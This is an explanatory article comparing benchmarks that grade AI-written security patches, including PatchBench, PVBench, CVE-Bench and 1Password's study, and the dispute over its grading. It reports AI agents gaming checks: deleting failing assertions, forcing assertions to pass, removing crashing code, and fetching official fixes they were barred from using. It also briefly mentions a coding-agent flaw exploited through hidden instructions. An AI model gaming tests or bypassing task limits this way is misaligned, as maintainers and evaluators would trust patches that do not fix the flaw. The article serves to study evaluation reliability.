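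The researchers sorted the inputs by running each on the vulnerable program and on the program with the reference patch. Inputs that crashed only the vulnerable program went into the crashing set, and inputs that crashed neither went into the harmless set. Inputs that crashed both were left out, so PatchBench won't penalise an agent for leaving any gap that the reference patch also leaves.

The security check requires that no input in the crashing set causes a sanitizer error in the agent's patched program. The program may either reject the input or process it safely. There are also three checks for damage to legitimate behaviour:

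- No harmless input may cause a sanitizer error.
- On every harmless input, the program must produce the same output as the program with the reference patch. Depending on the project, this might be a decoded value, a file or the result of a function.
- The program must pass every project test that the program with the reference patch passes.

The output check is a form of differential testing in which the reference patch defines the correct behaviour. Comparing outputs with the vulnerable program's would have penalised a correct mruby patch for correcting wrong answers. PatchBench also ran the reference version three times and discarded any input whose output varied, so that random differences wouldn't count against an agent.

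An agent solves a task only if its patch passes the security check and all three checks on legitimate behaviour.

### Scores under the stricter test

Each agent got the source code, the sanitizer report and the PoC. It could not search the web and could spend at most $5 per task. Eight of the 11 agents were general-purpose, and several of those ran in OpenHands, an open-source program that works with models from different companies. The other three were the leading AI Cyber Challenge systems, updated to use recent models. The figures are percentages of the 213 tasks.

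| Agent | Stopped the original PoC | Passed the security check | Passed the behaviour checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
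| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 60.6 | 31.5 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

On average, the agents stopped the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%, so replaying the PoC alone overstated their success rate by a factor of 1.83. The best agent stopped the PoC in 97.2% of tasks and solved 59.2%.

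More crashing inputs would have caught only part of the difference. For the best agent, the figures imply that 22.5% of patches passed the security check but failed on legitimate behaviour, 11.7% handled legitimate behaviour but failed the security check, and 6.6% failed both. A project that tested this agent's patches only against exploits, even dozens of them, would have wrongly accepted more than a fifth of the patches.

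The ranking changed too. GPT-5 in OpenHands came fourth at stopping the PoC but eighth in tasks solved. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also in OpenHands, stopped far fewer PoCs but solved slightly more tasks, so someone choosing between the two by replaying PoCs would have picked the one that wrote fewer correct patches.

Raising the spending limit to $25 per task barely helped. Codex reached 61.5% at $15 and then stopped improving, Claude Code rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 44.1% to 46.4%. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks, almost a third of the total. However, all the models ran at medium reasoning effort, so a higher setting might have helped more than the extra money did.

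These scores don't measure how often the agents would fix an ordinary flaw. On SEC-bench, the developers' fix lay outside the crash trace for only 92 of 300 flaws, and PatchBench contains only flaws of that kind. The rewritten code may also be harder to understand than code that people maintain, and Shen and colleagues didn't focus on separating the effect of that difficulty from the effect of blocking remembered fixes.

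The agents' instructions may also have lowered the scores. They required a root-cause fix that kept the program working correctly, but the only commands they included for checking a patch compiled the program and replayed the PoC. An agent that also had a command for running the project's tests might have caught some of its own regressions. Requiring a root-cause fix evidently isn't enough when the agent is given a much weaker test to pass.

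### Four kinds of bad patch

The most common mistake was a guard near the crash that covered too little. It accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check, and for slightly more than half of such patches from Claude Code and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For example, in the chemistry toolkit RDKit, Codex enlarged one list just before the program would have written past its end. With other inputs, the same bad values reached different lists, which still overflowed.

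Some patches stopped every crash but left or caused wrong behaviour because the agent hadn't found the faulty code. One flaw in assimp, a library that reads 3D models, involved a loop that skipped a face without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result, so any program using the library would have received a different model.

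Agents also deleted the code that crashed. This is sometimes right, as when a program frees the same memory twice and the agent removes the second free. But in nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, Buttercup deleted the whole section that extracted information about encrypted connections. GenProg often passed tests in much the same way more than a decade earlier.

A rarer mistake was to block the PoC with a condition so broad that it also rejected valid inputs, as the overcautious maintainer of the invented document service did with "seed-archive". Shen and colleagues think this was less common because agents usually write checks that are too narrow.

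Without the output check to catch these patches, the average share of tasks solved would have been 8.1 percentage points higher, and the share for GPT-5 in OpenHands would have been 11.3 points higher. Two good patches may behave differently, so comparing outputs could fail a correct one. The researchers therefore read all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output check, and every one was wrong. Fifteen had missed the faulty code and three had rejected too much. This is good evidence that the check didn't unfairly fail Codex, although the researchers didn't review any other agent's patches this way.

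The project tests also rejected many patches. On average, the patched programs passed them in 79.9% of tasks, compared with 75.5% for the output check and 95.7% for the check for new sanitizer errors. Team Atlanta's count of wrong patches doesn't show how many such tests catch, because it included only patches that had already passed them.

### Patches that were wrong and still passed

Shen and colleagues also read patches that PatchBench had accepted, and found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis left part of the root cause in place. The fuzzers hadn't produced any input that exposed these mistakes. For Codex, this is about nine of 126 patches, and not counting them would lower its success rate from 59% to about 55%. Both error rates are well below the roughly 20% in Team Atlanta's test, though the flaws and models were different.

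A maintainer with a newly reported flaw can't run the same test, because there is no reference patch yet. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program's outputs with those of the vulnerable one, but acknowledge that this check is weaker. The maintainer also needs another way to select the crashing inputs, since PatchBench uses the reference patch to decide which crashes come from the flaw.

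Another way to test a patch without a reference patch is to attack the patched program. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, had one AI agent write a patch and another look for a way around it. In 41 of 101 runs (41%), another exploit still worked after the patch had blocked the first one. They confirmed each exploit by running it but didn't automatically check how different it was from the earlier ones, so they treat 41% as an upper limit on the share of runs with a distinct exploit. The agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might write better patches, find more ways around them, or both.

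### Newer models and a later benchmark

PatchBench's 59.2% is not the best that AI can do now, because there are newer models than the two strongest it tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Testing it might have partly measured Opus 4.8, because Fable 5 automatically hands certain cybersecurity requests to that model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September, the month of the PatchBench paper. By mid-November, developers could also use GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

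Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a ranking dated 5 November, covers some newer models. Its 56 patching tasks test each patch with the original PoC and hidden inputs, and compare the patched program's behaviour with that of the maintainers' version. Its overall scores can't be compared with PatchBench's, because they combine patching with finding flaws and count refusals as failures. GPT-6 Sol scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.1%, well below many weaker models, and refusals are a likely reason.

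CyberBench also accepts some narrow patches. For a flaw in the smart-card software OpenSC, three models passed with small changes in one file, while the maintainers had made a broader fix in two other files. Vals AI concludes from such cases that a local patch can pass if it blocks the path to the crash.

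## PVBench and CVE-Bench: how added tests change the score

PatchBench had to make a reference version of each program and run it on generated inputs to find out what a correctly patched program should do. Maintainers often record some of this themselves when they fix a flaw, by adding a test that runs the program on the input that used to break it and checks that the result is now right. Evaluations of AI-written patches had mostly ignored these added tests and run only the ones that existed before the fix.

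In March 2026, Yu, Shi and colleagues released PVBench, a benchmark of 209 flaws, to measure how much difference the added tests make. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, their paper, calls these "PoC+" tests. The flaws come from 20 C and C++ projects, including the PHP and Python interpreters and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The researchers kept a flaw only if they could reproduce it, the maintainers had written a test for it, and the fix added no new features, because a test for a new feature would fail even a correct repair.

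### What a PoC+ test checks

PHP's range() function makes a list of the values between two endpoints. If a script gave it a number and a numeral stored as text, PHP could treat both as text and crash. The maintainers corrected the faulty condition, so PHP now converts the text to a number and returns the list. An AI system instead added a check just before the point where PHP crashed. If either endpoint isn't text, the check raises an error.

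Both patches stopped the PoC and passed PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept mixed endpoints, and the AI-written patch breaks scripts that use them. That patch fails the maintainers' new test, which makes a call with mixed endpoints and compares the result with the correct list. PatchBench's security check might have accepted the patch because the program no longer crashes. Only a harmless input or a project test could have exposed the problem.

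The form of a PoC+ test depends on the project:

- In 11 of the projects, the test compares the program's output on the PoC with a saved copy of the correct output.
- In four libraries, the PoC is a short program that calls the library's functions, and the maintainers add a check after each call.
- In the other five, which run scripts, the maintainers add lines to the PoC script that check its own results, such as whether the right kind of error occurs.

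Writing such a test normally involves running the correctly patched program and recording what it does. A maintainer dealing with a new flaw doesn't have that program yet, so Yu and colleagues recommend the tests mainly for evaluating AI systems.

### How many accepted patches failed

Yu and colleagues tested PatchAgent and San2Patch, which specialise in vulnerabilities, and SWE-Agent, a general coding agent. They ran each one with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4. The model versions dated from April and May 2025, so they were almost a year old when the paper appeared. Each of the six combinations of agent and model made five attempts per flaw, for a total of 6,270 attempts.

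In 2,952 attempts, the patch stopped the proof-of-concept (PoC) exploit and passed the existing tests, but 1,250 of these patches (42.3%) failed the added PoC+ tests. Counting the PoC+ tests lowered the success rate of the best combination, PatchAgent with Sonnet 4, from 83.5% to 50.1%. Across all six combinations, between 32.3% and 49.8% of the patches that passed the original checks failed the PoC+ tests.

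For about 65 flaws, every patch that passed the older checks also passed the PoC+ tests, and for about 59, every such patch failed them. Yu and colleagues conclude that success depends mostly on the flaw. That seems right, but the tests for some of the 59 may have been too strict. One test for libxml2, which reads XML files, checks the exact wording of an error message, so a patch that rejected the same bad file with a different message could be just as safe and still fail.

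### Why they failed

The researchers compared all 1,250 failures with the maintainers' patches by hand. They attributed 680 to violated specifications, meaning the AI system changed the right part of the code but broke intended behaviour, as it did in PHP.

Another 515 patches addressed the wrong root cause. In one Python case, a script could delete a list that every object of a certain kind is supposed to have, and creating a new object then crashed the interpreter. The AI system added a check where the crash occurred, while the maintainers changed the code that creates the objects so that it raises an error if the list is missing.

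The last 55 showed poor coding practice, which can be serious. In LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, an AI-written patch tried to detect overflow (a sum too large to store) by checking whether the result had become smaller. C++ lets compilers assume that this kind of overflow never happens, so the check may be missing from the compiled program even though a reviewer would see it in the source code.

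None of these categories covers a valid patch that a test wrongly rejected. Yu and colleagues also put a patch in the root-cause group if it changed a different function from the maintainers' patch, but such a patch can still be correct. A small share of the failed patches are therefore probably correct.

They also read the 1,702 patches that passed every test, including the maintainers' own. About 74% were equivalent to the maintainers' patch, and another 16% worked but were slower or harder to follow. The remaining 172, or 10%, got round a check without fixing the flaw. Some set aside far more memory than the program needed. Others deleted a failing assertion, or changed a variable just before it so that the assertion would always pass.

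### The October 2026 reliability study

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) examined how much a score depends on how people run the test. Two of the three researchers had also worked on PVBench, so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence. The new study used 112 bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 projects.

Each patch went through four phases:

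1. **Build.** The patched program must compile.
2. **PoC.** The program runs the PoC ten times and must never crash from the flaw, since some flaws appear only on some runs.
3. **Existing tests.** The program must pass the tests the project had before the fix.
4. **Developer's test.** The evaluators add the maintainers' new test and run the tests again.

Le and colleagues then changed one condition at a time and ran the agent program OpenCode once under each. The last row below compares Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Claude Opus 4.7, and the other rows use only Sonnet 4.0.

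| What changed | Bugs | Stopped the PoC | Passed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent told how to build and test, C/C++ | 25 | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| The same, Go | 62 | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| The same, Rust | 25 | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| Agent given the PoC as readable code, Go | 62 | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| Agent given the PoC as a data file, C/C++ | 25 | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |
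| Newer model, all languages | 112 | 77.7% → 90.2% | 43.8% → 60.7% |

Build instructions helped most in C and C++, where projects have no standard way to compile, so an agent without instructions may struggle to test its own work. The 20-point rise represents only five bugs, but the model stayed the same. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests asking the vendor of an AI patching tool what build and test instructions its prompt included and whether the score included tests the maintainers wrote.

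Le and colleagues attribute the large effect of the Go PoCs to the information they contain. A short Go program shows which function fails and how someone would call it, whereas a data file shows very little, and the agents working on C and C++ already had a crash report. The agents with a Go PoC could also see the test used to grade them, a situation Smith and colleagues warned about in 2015. These agents stopped the PoC for 16 more bugs but passed the developer's test for only four more.

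The models were again fairly old. Sonnet 4.0 dates from May 2025, and even Opus 4.7 is older than the Opus 4.8 that PatchBench tested. Patches from Sonnet 4.5, which came between the two in the table, stopped the PoC for 84.8% of the bugs and passed the developer's test for 48.2%.

The researchers write that success on the developer's tests improved "much more slowly" than success on the PoC. Their figures don't clearly support this. Between the oldest and newest models, success on the developer's tests rose by 17 points and success on the PoC rose by 12.5. But the PoC score had less room to rise, and PoC failures fell by more than half, while failures on the developer's tests fell by less than a third. Of the 101 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the PoC, 33 failed the developer's test. At least 94% of each model's patches passed the existing tests, so those tests would have caught few of the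 33.

Test setup mistakes can also change the score. In separate runs with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5, one agent fetched the published fix from the web, another found a closely related fix in the project's history, and a third read a file that led it to the answer. These agents got credit for fixes they hadn't worked out themselves.

One evaluation mistake lowered scores instead of raising them. An agent correctly fixed a flaw in Fiber, a tool for building websites in Go, and sensibly added its own test. The maintainers had changed the same test file, so the evaluators' script couldn't add the maintainers' test and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of the cases in one complete run. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

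Yu and colleagues treat a score on maintainers' tests as an upper limit on the true success rate, while Le and colleagues treat it as a lower limit. It is an upper limit if the tests never reject a valid patch, and a lower limit if they never accept a bad one. The 172 patches that got round a check show that the score is not a strict lower limit, and a much smaller benchmark shows that it is not always an upper limit either.

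### CVE-Bench and its correction

CVE-Bench, by the independent researcher Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro, covers 20 flaws in 18 Python projects. Two other benchmarks have the same name. One measures how well AI agents attack software. It had scoring problems of its own, and *CVE-Bench v2.0* explains how the developers stopped agents from earning credit through shortcuts. The other, from 2025, has 509 flaws to repair.

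In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, Gatti Pinheiro (2026) tested five models on each flaw under three conditions, for 300 runs in total. The model got the full advisory, a description of the attack without the flaw's location in the code, or the location with only a hint of what was wrong. It could read and edit files and run the project's tests, but it had no web access or command line and could take at most 20 turns. A hidden security test and the project's existing tests then checked the result.

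Gatti Pinheiro planned to use the maintainers' tests, but many of the fixes came without any. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty on a larger scale in *PATCHEVAL*. They found 442 public PoCs for 1,000 flaws and could make only 192 of them work in the time they allowed. Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write the missing tests from the advisory, the vulnerable code and the fix, and checked that each test failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one.

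This check is sensible, but it tries the test on only one correct fix. On 28 May 2026, Gatti Pinheiro announced that five of the 20 security tests had rejected valid fixes that differed from the maintainers'. A test based on one fix can easily depend on an incidental detail, such as the kind of error the program raises, though the announcement doesn't explain why these five tests rejected valid fixes.

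Correcting the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four of its 60 runs. The ranking stayed the same, but the differences between OpenAI's models and those of Poolside, a smaller AI company, became statistically significant. With the corrected tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 50%, followed by the much cheaper GPT-5.4 nano with 48% and GPT-5.4 mini with 43%. Poolside's two Laguna models solved 33% and 32%. These scores partly reflect the limits on the agents, since GPT-5.5 made no edit in more than a quarter of its runs. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

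The hidden tests were still useful. JupyterHub, which lets many people share a computing service, had a check against forged web requests with exemptions that were too broad. GPT-5.4 mini found the right file, removed one exemption and passed all the existing tests, but it left the exemption that attackers could use.

### When the official fix still crashes

All these tests treat the maintainers' fix as correct. While building CVE-Bench, Gatti Pinheiro came across fixes that looked insufficient and others that introduced a new vulnerability, but didn't report them to the maintainers.

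More systematic evidence comes from *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that writes PoCs. Given 203 known flaws in 10 C and C++ projects, the system reproduced 130. The paper also reports 32 "post-patch vulnerabilities", where an input crashed the officially patched version as well.

Desai and colleagues say the patch may have been incomplete, or the input may have triggered a different flaw that the patch was never meant to cover. They don't report how many cases fall under each explanation, so 32 isn't a count of incomplete fixes. Some inputs may have reached unrelated code, which would favour the second explanation. Some official patches may also have been mislabelled, since the flaws come from ARVO, which listed the wrong fix for the Skia flaw.

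Tests based on an incomplete official fix may accept an AI-written patch with the same gap, or reject a more thorough patch because it behaves differently. For example, a 2026 study by the password-manager company 1Password had a faulty reference patch for a Linux kernel flaw.

### False acceptances and false rejections

Some benchmark tests are faulty whatever patch they are used on. *ExploreRepair* (2026), which presents an AI repair system, had to drop cases from both of the existing benchmarks it reused. In one, five of the 40 security tests already passed on the vulnerable program, so a patch that did nothing would have passed too. In the other, Wei and colleagues' PatchEval, seven of 176 cases had tests that didn't compile with the vulnerable code, so even a good patch could fail.

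| Study | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Older checks passed up to 1,250 bad patches, and PoC+ tests passed 172 | Not counted |
| Le and colleagues | PoC replay passed up to 33 bad patches from Opus 4.7 | A correct fix for Fiber, after two sets of tests collided |
| Gatti Pinheiro | Existing tests passed a patch that left JupyterHub's flaw open | Five of 20 security tests rejected valid fixes |
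| *ExploreRepair* | Five of 40 tests passed on unpatched programs | Seven of 176 cases had tests that didn't compile |

A stricter test tends to accept fewer bad patches but reject more good ones. Comparing exact output catches the bad PHP patch but can reject a good patch over the wording of a message. Maintainers should usually prefer the stricter test, because after a false rejection they only need to look at the patch again. The choice is harder for AI developers who train models on benchmark results. Le and colleagues warn that false acceptances train a model to write superficial patches, and that false rejections make it less likely to write correct ones.

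## The 1Password study: 6,080 patches, Copy Fail and a dispute over grading

PatchBench and PVBench judged patches by running the patched programs, whereas a 2026 study from the password-manager company 1Password relied mainly on AI models to grade patches that the same models had written. Its main result, widely reported in the press, was that two leading models cleanly fixed the flaw in only 26.0% of their patches. Critics have objected to the grades, the prompts and the lack of any comparison with human programmers. One of the official fixes used as a reference for grading also contained an error.

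### Six flaws and 6,480 attempts

In August 2026, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six serious flaws in open-source software. The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes touched several files, functions or code paths.

| Software | What it is | What the flaw let an attacker do | Severity |
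|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Web browser | Escape the sandbox that confines web pages | 8.3 |
| Linux kernel | Core of the operating system | Gain higher privileges on a machine they could already use | 7.8 |
| Spring AI | Toolkit for adding AI models to Java programs | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| ActiveMQ | Passes messages between programs | Run code after logging in | 8.8 |
| Exim | Mail server | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
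| Gemini CLI | Google's coding agent | Run code through instructions hidden in text the agent reads | 10.0 |

All six flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. Hoodlet explained in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the researchers chose recent flaws so that the models would be unlikely to remember the fixes.

These flaws are harder than usual, since most of the human security fixes that Li and Paxson studied stayed within one function. The models would probably have done better on a typical flaw.

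Each model worked in three modes. It wrote a patch in one go, revised its patch with an automatic validator, or explored the problem freely. For each flaw, the researchers wrote nine prompts that differed in style, instructions, and the accuracy and completeness of their information. With 20 attempts at each combination of mode and prompt, each model made 540 attempts per flaw, for a total of 6,480 across all models and flaws. An attempt cost $2.11 on average with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026).

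The agents weren't allowed to look up the official fix, but they appeared to try in 400 attempts. Cheating tends to raise the share of clean fixes, so the researchers excluded these attempts, which left 6,080 patches.

The 6,080 patches cover only six flaws, about a thousand patches for each, and 1Password says the share of clean fixes varied considerably between flaws. If each flaw counts equally, adding a seventh that the models always fixed cleanly would raise the average share from 26% to about 37%, while adding one they never fixed cleanly would lower it to about 22%.

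### One clean fix in four

The graders put each patch into one of five classes. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* lists separate figures for the last three classes, which 1Password combines into a single figure, 53.9%.

| Did it fix the flaw? | What else did it do? | Share of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Nothing harmful | 26.0% |
| Yes | Wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
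| No | Added no new vulnerability | 49.3% |
| Yes | Added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| No | Added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The second class consists largely of regressions, such as patches that rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones, but it also includes patches that weakened security by replacing an allowlist with a blocklist.

More than a third of the patches in the first two classes, including some clean fixes, were what the researchers call fragile. These patches blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation itself in the program.

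Spring AI, for example, could pass a user's text to an evaluator, a component that runs short expressions written in a small programming language. An attacker could therefore send an expression that ran harmful code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the user's text, marking them so that the evaluator treats them as plain text. This can stop the expression in the proof of concept, but it leaves the unsafe evaluator in place, and a different expression might still reach it. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run harmful code.

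Log4j's maintainers took much the same approach in their first fix for Log4Shell.

1Password says on its research page that 17% of the AI-written patches fixed the flaw robustly. That is about two thirds of 26.0%, so it is probably the share of patches that were both clean and not fragile.

### What wrong guidance did

Vulnerability reports often suggest a cause or a fix, and the suggestion can be wrong. The study imitated this by putting false information in some of its prompts. According to 1Password, 31% of the patches were clean when all the information was correct, but only 15% were when the prompt was wrong about the root cause or the fix.

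山下 (2026), in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, reports that 24.7% of the patches were clean when the models were given no suggested fix, compared with only 7.4% when they were given a plausible but wrong one. Correct information seems to help only a little. In some cases, a model followed the prompt even though its own tools had returned contradictory information.

Another account of the paper, flyingpenguin's hostile security-blog critique *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), seems to show a far larger benefit from correct guidance. It gives a "fix rate" of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. Neither source explains why one gives 65% and the other 31%. Most likely, the 65.0% includes every patch that closed the flaw, even if it changed other behaviour, while the 31% includes only clean patches. A gap of roughly this size is plausible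 because, across the whole study, more than two in five of the patches in the first two classes changed other behaviour.

The figures for wrong guidance are harder to reconcile. If 15.2% is also the broader measure, it fits well with the 7.4% of clean patches that 山下 reports. But 1Password's 15% is also supposed to be a share of clean patches. It may cover a wider set of prompts, since it includes those that were wrong about either the cause or the fix.

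The false prompts explain only a small part of the low overall score. Without them, the share of clean fixes would have been 31% instead of 26.0%. Even so, a maintainer who is unsure of a flaw's cause may do better to leave the guess out of the prompt. Examiners should include misleading reports in their tests, because some real reports are wrong, but publish those results separately.

### Copy Fail and its official fix

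Copy Fail is the nickname of CVE-2026-31431, the Linux flaw in the study. It was in the part of the kernel that encrypts and decrypts data for ordinary programs. An earlier change had made one component work "in place", writing the result over the input, even though the two came from different areas of memory. A user with an ordinary account could exploit this to gain higher privileges.

The official fix mostly reversed the earlier change. Herbert Xu, who wrote the fix, said that working in place had brought "no benefit" there and removed the complicated code that supported it. His fix is dated 26 March 2026. On 14 April, Walter (2026), in *6.18.22*, asked the kernel developers about it because Linux 6.18.22 included it. The CVE record, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026), appeared on 22 April and now lists the flaw as exploited. Anyone who studied the kernel's changes therefore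 had at least eight days to examine the fix before the record was public.

The fix also contained an off-by-one error, which makes a program handle one item too many or too few. The maintainers corrected it in the next commit (a recorded code change), according to flyingpenguin. The Linux distribution openEuler included at least eleven changes in its own update for Copy Fail. One of them repairs an overflow in how the kernel reassigns pages of memory, and may be the correction for the off-by-one error.

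Mierczuk and colleagues found the same error in 248 of 783 AI-written patches (129 of 400 from GPT-5.5 and 119 of 383 from Opus 4.8). They found it by comparing each rewritten function with the corrected official code, so this count doesn't depend on the AI graders. The graders had caught only 24 of the 248.

The models made 1,080 attempts at Copy Fail, so the count leaves out 297 of them. The exclusions for cheating could account for all 297 only if nearly three quarters of the 400 excluded attempts were for this flaw.

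The models may have made the error for the same reason as the maintainers. Much of the official fix restores older code, and an agent that reverted to that code could have reintroduced an old mistake.

### When the answer key is wrong

The graders had instructions to treat the maintainers' fix as correct. For Copy Fail, they received the first commit but not the correction, so a patch with the off-by-one error matched the fix they were given. A patch that avoided the error would have differed from that fix, and a strict grader could have marked it down for changing the program's behaviour. There is no evidence that this happened.

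The graders reported a new vulnerability in 4.5% of all patches. Adding the 224 patches in which they missed the error would raise this to about 8%, if none of those patches already counted for another new vulnerability. The researchers acknowledged in the paper that their rate left out almost all cases of the error, but they did not change the figure.

A better grader might not have helped much, because an expert told to trust the same answer key could have made the same mistake. So could an automatic test that compared each patched program's output with the official version's. PatchBench's hand-checked reference patches reduce this risk. For Copy Fail, reading the next change to the same code would probably have been enough to catch the mistake.

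### How far to trust the grades

Each patch was graded twice, once by the model that wrote it, in a new session with a separate prompt, and once by the other model. The published results average the two grades because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. Averaging can reduce the effect of favouritism, but it can't correct for errors that both models miss, and both graders missed about nine in ten of the Copy Fail errors.

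The automatic grades agreed with the researchers' own review 65.9% of the time. flyingpenguin concludes that the graders were wrong one time in three, which may be too harsh. If agreement meant choosing the same one of the five classes, grades that differed only on whether a successful fix had also changed some other behaviour would count as disagreements. The study also sent patches to people when the two models disagreed, so the patches people reviewed may have been harder than average to grade. Even so, the grades are too unreliable to support a figure as precise as 26.0%.

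The known grading errors make the AI-written patches look better than they were. The Chrome flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Among patches with the right overall design, between 38.5% and 41.9% moved the flaw into a callback, a function that runs later, and the graders scored many of these as clean. That makes two of the six flaws on which the researchers found their graders too lenient. The true share of clean fixes under the study's conditions could well be below 26.0%.

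Flyingpenguin's description of the report as false could therefore mislead readers into thinking the patches were better than 1Password reported. The post also accuses 1Password of disinformation because its researchers knew about the grading errors when they published. But they described those errors in their own paper, which suggests they weren't trying to deceive people. It is fair to make the narrower complaint that the abstract and the announcement gave the headline figures without mentioning the errors, since most readers would have seen nothing else.

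Other criticisms concern how carefully the 1Password paper was prepared. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) criticizes it for arithmetic errors and for claiming that very little earlier work existed. The paper cites 19 sources, while the PatchBench paper cites 73. A diagram of the grading process is supposed to use asterisks to mark the steps that AI agents carried out, but Hussain found none. These are reasons for caution, though none shows that a particular result is wrong.

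### Trail of Bits and the 86%

Trail of Bits answered in September with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, which focuses on how the researchers ran the agents. The main objections, which Wheeler (2026) summarizes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, are that the researchers told the agents to apply the wrong fix in some prompts, prohibited testing in others, and ran the models only at their default reasoning settings.

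The ban on testing may have hurt the results more than the wrong fixes did, because it could have lowered the scores even when the information was correct. In Le and colleagues' study, an agent working on C and C++ programs stopped the PoC more often once it knew how to build and test them. The default settings, medium effort for GPT-5.5 and high for Opus 4.8, are easier to defend. Many developers never change them, so the results are relevant to ordinary use, but they don't show the models' best performance.

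Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, excluding cases where the agent appeared to have used the official fix. It warned that this figure greatly overstates the success rate. The 86% and 26.0% figures are compatible because they come from different sets of patches and from tests of very different strictness. PatchBench showed a similar gap between stopping the proof-of-concept exploit and solving the task.

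Opus 4.8, which was tested in both studies, solved 56.8% of PatchBench's tasks when running in Claude Code. 1Password's two models together produced clean fixes in 31% of attempts, even when given correct information. PatchBench's tasks weren't easy either, but the fixes in the 1Password study were more complicated, which may explain much of the gap. The limits on testing may explain some of it. Lenient grading in the 1Password study can't explain the gap, because it would have raised the 31% figure and made the gap smaller.

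### No human comparison

The study doesn't show how often skilled people would have fixed the same flaws. flyingpenguin points out that the paper examines human fixes in only two projects, the Linux kernel and the web server freenginx, and that the first attempt in each was defective. Those fixes drew attention because of their defects, so they can't be used to estimate how often people fail.

The much lower failure rates Li and Paxson found for human fixes aren't a fair comparison either. Those fixes had passed whatever review their projects required, and most were probably for simpler flaws, while the AI-written patches were first drafts. In a fair test, engineers would write first drafts for the same six flaws, with the same information and limits, and reviewers would grade all the patches without knowing who or what wrote them.

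Without such a test, it is hard to judge the paper's most practical claim, that AI may be a poor use of resources for complex flaws. According to Wheeler, the researchers expect reviewers to spend most of their time rejecting bad patches. They also argue that anyone who understands a flaw well enough to judge a patch could often have written a good one. That is plausible for flaws like Copy Fail, but the study's cost figures leave out the work of confirming that a patch is right, so they don't show whether using AI takes less work than writing the fix by hand. Team Atlanta's experiment also suggests that a model can improve the odds of getting a good patch by choosing among several before a person reads any.

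### Interests on both sides

1Password sells security products and used the paper to launch a research team, so it benefited from a striking result. Trail of Bits has a more direct interest in the dispute because the paper criticises two patches from Patch the Planet, a project it works on with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes in the project's first week. Trail of Bits also released its own tools for testing and reviewing fixes alongside its response.

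Hussain used to work at Trail of Bits and says the company was also the most recent former employer of the paper's three authors.

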